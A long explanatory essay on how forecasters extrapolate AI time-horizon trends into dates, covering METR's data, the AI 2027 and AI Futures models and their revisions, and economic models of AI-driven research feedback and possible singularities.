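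In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of larger models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone. A jump combined with a modest change in slope is harder to rule out, because the graph has only a few points after the jump.

### One bend or steady acceleration?

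The doubling time keeps shrinking if growth accelerates steadily, but drops once and then stays constant if the slope changes only once. These patterns lead to very different futures but can be almost impossible to tell apart in a short data series.

Suppose an AI system's time horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every six months for a year and a half, then every three months for another year and a half. A forecaster who measures it every six months gets seven points. The table shows these values alongside two smooth curves fitted to them on a logarithmic scale. In the first, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year. The second is a hyperbola with a singularity at year 4.5.

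| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 1.5 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change of slope | 4 min | 16 min | 32 min | 2.1 hours | 34 hours | 550 hours |
| Steadily rising growth rate | 4.2 min | 15 min | 39 min | 2.0 hours | 36 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Hyperbola | 3.9 min | 17 min | 41 min | 1.9 hours | 38 hours | 22,000 hours |

Both smooth curves come within 27% of all seven points, while measurements of actual time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so nobody could choose between the three curves from the first three years. One year later the curves differ by a factor of 40, and half a year after that the hyperbola goes to infinity.

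The seven points came from two joined exponentials, but fitting a hyperbola to them still produces a singularity date. A hyperbola cannot represent a sudden bend, so the fitted curve approximates it with a continuous acceleration that extends into the future.

A similar problem limits what we can conclude from METR's data. In the reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the four equally good fits to the logarithm of the time horizon gave these average dates for two later levels.

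| Shape | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The dates from the first three shapes differ by less than a year for the nearer level and by more than two and a half years for the further one.

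None of the four had a sudden bend. When the author added METR's older results, a visible kink appeared around mid-2024 that a single smooth curve fit poorly. This matches Epoch AI's account of a change with reasoning models. If there was a bend, the evidence for acceleration comes mostly from comparing models from before and after it. More years of data from before 2024 would then help little in judging whether growth is still accelerating, which depends on the doubling times of models released since.

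The same reanalysis shows how a large error in the level of METR's time horizons can matter less to a forecast than the choice of the trend's shape. Its author calculated that METR's horizons for an 80% success rate were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others that take people the same time. The author expected this correction to move forecast dates by only about a year. METR's Thomas Kwa and a statistician who works with METR disagreed with the tenfold estimate, and the statistician's own model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's.

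### An S-curve with its steepest point in the past

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, so if the curve is right, growth has been slowing since then.

That curve implies a ceiling, because a symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its value at the steepest point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes in June, its steepest point, and would level off at about three and a half hours.

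Models exceeded this ceiling almost at once. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data, and METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, with an interval from under 2 hours to 21 hours. METR published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports the next result in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that lies entirely above the ceiling. By November 2026 METR's estimates had reached 27 hours.

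The fit failed partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the last few models. Plotted in minutes, an exponential looks nearly flat for years and then very steep, and a few points on the steep part can resemble the middle of an S-curve. METR had given a related warning that small differences in data from the early part of an S-curve can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

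The paper's main model treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two parts, the abilities of the base language model and the gains from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. The base curve was steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would be steepest on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

An exponential trend that doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute time horizon would have reached about six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February. Four and a half months after the predicted divergence, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Changes in METR's tasks make the comparison rough, but horizons clearly did not plateau near six hours that summer.

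Ge and colleagues didn't present either curve as a rigorous forecast and asked readers to check which models predicted better as new data came in. The failed dates don't undermine their argument about why growth looks exponential. If capability is a product of several technologies that each level off, new technologies have to keep arriving to sustain growth. Predicting continued exponential growth then means predicting that breakthroughs will continue at roughly the same rate.

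Their theorem, however, does not explain the recent speed-up. It covers a product of S-curves that all exist from the start, and the growth rate of such a product can only fall. For example, if three curves grow at the same rate but level off in turn, their product grows at three times that rate, then twice that rate, then at that rate, and finally stops growing. A speed-up requires a factor that starts contributing later. The model they fitted to the data has such a factor, because reasoning multiplies the base abilities only in models that can reason.

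### A test for "jolts"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a direct test of whether a capability's acceleration is increasing. The test smooths the capability's time series, estimates its third derivative and looks for periods in which that derivative stays positive. Orban calls the third derivative, which measures how fast acceleration is changing, the "jolt".

Orban tested the detector on simulated data. When there was little noise, it found 95% of the true jolts, with false alarms in 5% of cases. When there was a lot, it found 85%, with false alarms in 15%. Orban does not apply the detector to any real AI series in the paper, and writes that real-world confirmation must wait for suitable data.

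A positive third derivative, or jolt, doesn't show that growth is faster than exponential. An exponential e^(kt) has a third derivative of k³e^(kt), which is positive at every date even though the doubling time never changes. The curve t³ also has a positive third derivative, but its doubling time gets longer. Starting from year 10, it takes 2.6 years to double and another 3.3 years to double again. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt is not sufficient for shrinking doubling times, but still uses it to define superexponential growth, which is not the term's usual meaning.

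To test whether a series is growing faster than exponentially, take its logarithm and check whether the second derivative is positive. Exponential growth gives a straight line on a log scale, and the doubling time shrinks wherever that line bends upwards. This test needs less data than one that uses higher derivatives, because noise grows with each derivative. It doesn't show whether the bend will continue.

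### Linear on one scale, explosive on another

The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale. Suppose an AI system's score on a capabilities index rises by 10 points a year, and its time horizon doubles with every 5 points. The last column gives its success rate on tasks that take a person 16 hours, calculated using the earlier formula with β = 0.6.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
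|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | 8% |
| 1 | 140 | 4 hours | 23% |
| 2 | 150 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 160 | 64 hours | 77% |
| 4 | 170 | 256 hours | 92% |

The index rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially and the success rate follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude after year 2 that progress had started to slow, while someone who saw only the horizon might call it explosive, even though all three columns describe the same system. A scale that measures AI against people can even go to infinity, as the human-relative horizon nearly did for Claude Opus 4.5.

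"Faster than exponential" has a clear meaning for population and output because they have natural units, but AI capability has none. Tests can usually show which of two systems is better, but how much better depends on the choice of scale. Changing the scale can change the shape of the curve without changing the order of the systems. For example, Epoch AI's straight line for the logarithm of METR's horizons means exponential growth in hours. A hyperbola fitted to the index therefore describes a different trend from one fitted to the hours, and their singularity dates are not comparable.

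Time horizons depend on the kind of work, even though hours seem a more concrete unit. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam converted the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, so they are not direct measurements by METR. The best models in September 2026 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real work, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, so much of the gap came from comparing different models.

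If real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor, the trend keeps the same shape but reaches each level later. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or a delay of roughly two years at 3.6 months per doubling. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the time horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than METR's tasks suggest, and a forecast based on the benchmark would overestimate the pace of progress as well as the level.

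## How do AI forecasters turn a speeding-up trend into a date?

To get a date from time horizons, a forecaster needs four numbers: the horizon today, the threshold it must reach, the present doubling time, and how much shorter each doubling is than the last. The best-known forecast of this kind supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecast's model has since been corrected several times and then replaced, and the forecast dates have moved by years, first later and then earlier.

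### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour and the threshold is one month. Forecasters count working time, at about 2,000 hours a year, so a month is 167 hours. Getting from 1 hour to 167 hours takes log₂(167) = 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, AI reaches the threshold in about 30 months.

Now suppose each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the eighth would take only 1.9. If D is the present doubling time, s the shrinkage and n the number of doublings, the total is

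time = D × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]/s

In this example, the formula gives 40 × (1 − 0.9^7.4), or about 22 months. Shrinkage brings the threshold forward by eight months and also creates a singularity date at D/s, 40 months from the start.

### The model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system would not have to decide which research to do.

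The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It uses the horizon at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which is about a fifth as long as the usual 50% horizon. The main inputs are as follows.

- **Starting horizon:** 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.
- **Threshold:** 10 years for Lifland and 1.5 months for Jurkovic.
- **Present doubling time:** 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure and faster recent ones.
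- **Shrinkage:** 10% per doubling, with a probability of 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic. Otherwise the doubling time usually stays constant, with a small chance that it grows.
- **Cost and speed:** 4 months added for making the system cheap and fast enough.
- **Unreleased models:** 1.2 months subtracted, because companies have their best models before the public does.

Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real projects, measured against the best engineers. He raised the threshold to 10 years for METR's tasks because they give clearer feedback than real projects, and METR's testers are less skilled and less familiar with the code. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could do a year's work.

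The table shows how long the trend alone would take from 15 minutes, before any of the other adjustments.

| Threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

If the doubling time is constant, Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date by 28 months. If the doubling time shrinks, the same disagreement changes the date by less than 8 months, because the trend reaches both thresholds shortly before the singularity date, which is December 2028 if the count starts in March 2025.

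The model also assumes that AI speeds up the research that improves it. At the start, AI makes software progress about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland's median estimate is that this rises to 8.5 times by the time the superhuman coder arrives. The growth of computing power, which accounts for the other half of progress, does not speed up. With all of Lifland's inputs at their medians, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 with shrinkage and September 2028 without it. Without the speedup from AI, these dates would be roughly mid-2028 and mid-2031, so this assumption mattered about as much as the shrinkage.

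Lifland and Jurkovic then ran thousands of simulations, drawing most inputs from wide ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on those tasks, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between them and real work. Lifland allowed 18 months for handling longer tasks and 24.5 months for everything else, including large codebases, vague instructions and lower costs. AI's help with research then shortens the total, which gave a median of December 2028. After allowing for factors outside both models, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

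### Why would each doubling get easier?

The original write-up gave two main reasons. First, METR's horizons had been doubling faster since 2024, although this was based on few data points. Second, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

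*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, develops the second reason. Long tasks repeatedly require general skills such as planning, dividing work into parts and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs between subjects, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of these general skills. Improving them should therefore help with nearly all long tasks at once.

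Another argument, from METR, is that an AI that can do everything human experts can, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland tested this by imagining programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. If each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a correct answer, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 87% of the time. They would succeed more than 80% of the time even on tasks at which an ordinary programmer nearly always fails. Lifland still allows that success might fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would leave the horizon enormous but finite.

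The argument from infinity doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reached several years and only then start growing faster than exponentially. Lifland's intuition was that the shrinkage becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. Lifland estimated how much harder some steps were than others, without checking what the answers would imply for the model. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied shrinkage of about 7% per doubling, and comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years implied about 30%. The model uses a single rate throughout because Lifland found no better curve that was equally simple.

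### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal reviewed the model's code and objected that the write-up didn't give an equation for the curve or a reason for choosing 10%. The first version also treated the 10% as certain. A graph on the *AI 2027* website used a shrinkage of 15%, which would have put the singularity 30 months away instead of 45. The authors agreed that the graph did not come from the model, and later found that a bug had also given it the wrong shape.

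The argument from human tasks did not persuade titotal either. A one-month horizon is 4.4 doublings beyond a one-day horizon, so if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one month to two takes about 37% less time than going from one day to two. titotal expected the later step to take longer for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. An amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes experience. The recent speed-up was also weak evidence, because it could have been a one-time change to a faster exponential.

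Another of the original arguments, since withdrawn, had its conclusion backwards. The argument, made in a footnote, was that the trend was bending upwards more than it appeared to, because companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after finishing them. But if an early model waited seven months for release and a recent one waited only one, the time between their completion was six months longer than the time between their releases, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

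#### The starting horizon

In one test, a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the time to reach Jurkovic's threshold rises from 29 months to just under 45, still short of the singularity date. After that date the formula breaks down, and for 2030 it returns a complex number. titotal accepted that the curve might still be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but wanted evidence for it.

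The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because in their view the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. For the doubling time to be 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it must be about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, which puts the singularity more than 160 years away. This answers the nanosecond test, but the date still depends just as much on the shrinkage rate, which remained a judgement.

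#### The comparison with past data

When titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, the multiplier for AI's effect on the speed of software research fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI had slowed research down. The cause was a bug in the code, which raised the whole multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal percentage steps, making it 3.06 halfway. Lifland had meant to apply those steps only to the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so the halfway value should have been 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median forecast date by nine months.

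The curve with shrinkage had fitted METR's past horizons poorly, but the correction also made it fit them much better. The authors attributed this largely to luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing. The curve with a constant doubling time now fitted the earliest points worse.

Even a good fit would not have settled the question. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points. The first used the model's formula, with shrinkage of 8.4%, and the second had no singularity. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal also tried six sets of assumptions about which data to trust and what would happen next. The resulting dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to ten years away, and in one case it never arrived.

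The authors liked this part of the critique and said that their case for shrinkage rested mainly on the conceptual arguments. They and titotal still disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal warned against basing life decisions on it. The authors answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of publishing a wide range of dates, but it gives no reason to favour a particular year within the range.

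The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. An update dated May 2025 moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because it assumed that further software improvements would be harder to find. Fixing the multiplier bug as well moved the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

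### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group released the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model works through a loop instead of starting from a curve of time horizons against dates.

1. It multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the software. The product, called effective compute, measures how far AI has advanced.
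2. A curve converts effective compute into a time horizon, and a chosen threshold gives the amount needed for an automated coder.
3. The model projects the company's computing power and human workforce, both of which grow more slowly in later years.
4. It combines human work, AI work and computing power for experiments to find how much research gets done.
5. That research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the calculation repeats.

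The speed-up now comes partly from this loop, but step 2 still contains an assumed curve. At Lifland's median setting, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% less growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, than the one before. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replaced this curve with an exponential, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

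With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model with shrinkage. About two of those years came from the expectation that AI would help less with research before that point. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about a year. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new data had.

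### How the dates moved in 2026

New data brought the dates forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the automated coder more than a year earlier, because METR had revised its time horizons and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time-horizon threshold for the automated coder from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

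A horizon that starts at one hour reaches one working year in 60 months if it doubles every 5.5 months, and in 44 months if it doubles every 4. At the faster pace, lowering the threshold from three years to one brings the date forward by another six months. The lower threshold was a judgement call, and the horizon for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was moving at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The automated coder would arrive in 2028 at 65% of the predicted pace, or in mid-2027 at 75%.

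#### From time horizons to coding speed

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

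Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

This method doesn't need an uncertain threshold, but it depends on a starting value that is also uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would put the date in spring 2030.

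*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added another method, based on the leading AI company's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The authors acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

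#### The November update

The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

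They now focused on a "superhuman AI researcher", a harder milestone than the automated coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave the following dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
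| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least secure because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, most of which had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in the same way. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast became later, because AI's contribution had been growing less steeply in the simulations that met both conditions. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. All these dates also depend, directly or indirectly, on recent progress at one company.

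The next table shows how the two forecasters' medians moved. Its November entries give the year each forecaster thought the milestone would probably arrive.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

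The last change is larger than the difference in years, because the milestone is harder. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though Lifland and colleagues urged companies to slow it.

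## Would AI that improves AI grow hyperbolically?

AI that improves AI would grow hyperbolically only if better software sped up research by more than the growing difficulty of further improvements slowed it down, and if each round of improvement kept getting shorter with no lower limit. Current estimates don't settle whether the first condition holds. The second almost certainly fails at some point, though growth could be extremely fast before then.

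A fitted hyperbola can reliably predict future growth only if some mechanism keeps producing that growth. Human population stopped following its hyperbola in the 1960s, when greater wealth stopped leading to more people. A hyperbola fitted to AI would need its own feedback loop, and the one usually proposed is AI systems doing AI research.

### Solomonoff's model of 1985

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff wrote down equations for this loop four decades ago. In Ord's simplified version, human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI then takes over their work. Each doubling now also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next one takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

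Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used different numbers and included money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, both people and machines, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the machines have just matched the human community. R is yearly spending on more machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices.

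1. Spending adds machines: dc/dt = Rx.
2. Researchers make computing cheaper: dx/dt = 0.173cx. With c = 1, this doubles x every four years, the rate Solomonoff took from experience.
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dx/dc = 0.173c/R, so x = 1 + 0.0866(c² − 1)/R.
4. Putting this back into the first equation gives dc/dt = R + 0.0866(c² − 1).

The c² term matches the earlier equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2, so c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years with R = 1, 11.1 years with R = 0.1 and 21.5 years with R = 0.01. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 multiplies the wait by less than five.

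Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and about $100 million in 2025. Spending another $10 million a year from 2025 would lead to the "infinity point" around 2036. This assumed that someone had found a general theory of problem solving in the meantime, which Solomonoff thought could take 1 to 50 years.

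Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which had held only because radically new technologies, such as the transistor, kept arriving.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

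Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, however many there are and however much they have already discovered. Economists usually assume neither. Their standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β_f)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, it raises the speed by only about 52%, because people repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β_f, which is unrelated to the fitted curve's exponent β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β_f is 0.25, each doubling of technology lowers the percentage growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve by 16%.

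With a fixed number of human researchers and any positive β_f, growth is slower than exponential. AI changes this because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If A is the efficiency of the software and C is the available computing power, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β_f)

The exponent r is now 1 + λ − β_f. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β_f, and the curve exponent β is 1/(λ − β_f). Solomonoff's assumptions correspond to λ = 1 and β_f = 0, which give r = 2 and β = 1.

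The singularity date depends on the difference between λ and β_f, which is much harder to measure than either one. If λ is 0.6, β_f is 0.4 and efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the time left is 1 divided by 0.2, or five years. If both estimates could be wrong by 0.1, the singularity could be as little as two and a half years away, or it could never happen.

Ord points out that in this model the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence does not. The model therefore doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, and it may underestimate what AI could do, since a company could also use these researchers to make the next system smarter.

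### How large are the returns?

Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most detailed estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which builds on an earlier paper by Eth and Davidson. They consider a company with fixed computing power whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast. Experiments need computing power as well as labour, which limits how much extra labour helps, so Davidson and Houlden multiply λ by α, the share of research input that comes from labour. Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α.

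Their key number is the ratio λα/β_f, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. They also call it r, but "returns ratio" is clearer because it distinguishes this number from the exponent r above. The returns ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, and growth accelerates only when they are above 1.

Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, and then adjusted that estimate.

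- Training a system more efficiently also makes it more capable, which they guessed doubles the ratio to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4.
- Computing power for experiments would stop growing, which lowers it to 3.
- Researchers would no longer get easy gains from ever-larger hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Returns will probably worsen before AI takes over the research, which lowers it to 1.2.

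They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would at first accelerate. That probability follows almost directly from the range, since 58% of a distribution spread evenly over it on a logarithmic scale lies above 1. It also depends heavily on the guesses. Without the doubling in the first adjustment, the median would be 0.6, and the same calculation would give 27%.

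The next table shows how the singularity date depends on the returns ratio if software has no upper limit. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, automating the research immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, so software's doubling time drops from three months to 11 days.

| Returns ratio | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | never |
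| 1.0 | the same | never |
| 1.1 | 2% shorter | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 11 months |
| 1.7 | 8% shorter | 5 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 3 months |

At the median, λα is 0.3 and β_f is 0.25, so the exponent in the growth equation is only 1.05 and the curve exponent β is 20. A curve with this β is barely distinguishable from an exponential over a short record. A β of 20 is also far above the values of 1 to 3 that people usually choose when they fit hyperbolas to AI data.

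Davidson and Houlden don't predict these infinities, because their model includes a ceiling. They estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research, and they make the returns ratio fall steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If the ratio starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. Even so, they estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. Much of this probability comes from the initial eightfold jump, which doesn't depend on hyperbolic growth.

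According to its summary, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration. It attributes the uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models, and recommends targeted experiments instead of more fits to historical trends.

### What if researchers run out of useful work?

Davidson and Houlden's model makes the particularly questionable assumption that a 1% reduction in computing power can always be offset by a fixed percentage increase in labour, so enough extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If the two are less interchangeable than that, research with fixed computing power has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers take part. At that limit, improving AI no longer speeds up research, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find.

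Even with unlimited computing power, the speed of research would also be limited because some steps have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks how quickly a robot factory could double its productivity if any number of today's engineers joined the team. They couldn't do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements. The standard equation implies that enough engineers could, because L^λ grows without limit as L increases.

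Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or AIs can use at once. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. There are three cases.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds and growth can explode.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
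- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and it may never accelerate further.

Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others know, but this could be a one-time gain.

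Even if returns in software alone are weak, growth could accelerate once chips and the rest of the economy also feed back into AI progress, although that feedback is slower. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields whose discoveries help one another, and an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

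### Ord's two conditions

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. A system helps design its successor, the company trains and tests the successor, and only then can the successor help design the one after it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If the generation time is constant, no amount of improvement per round can produce a singularity. In Roodman's hand-worked economy, for example, each generation adds the square of the current level, so inputs grow from 1 to 2, 6 and 42. In continuous time this rule gives a hyperbola, but if every generation lasts 25 years, only four have passed after a century, and inputs are still finite. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a week.

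Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions.

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains must add up to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

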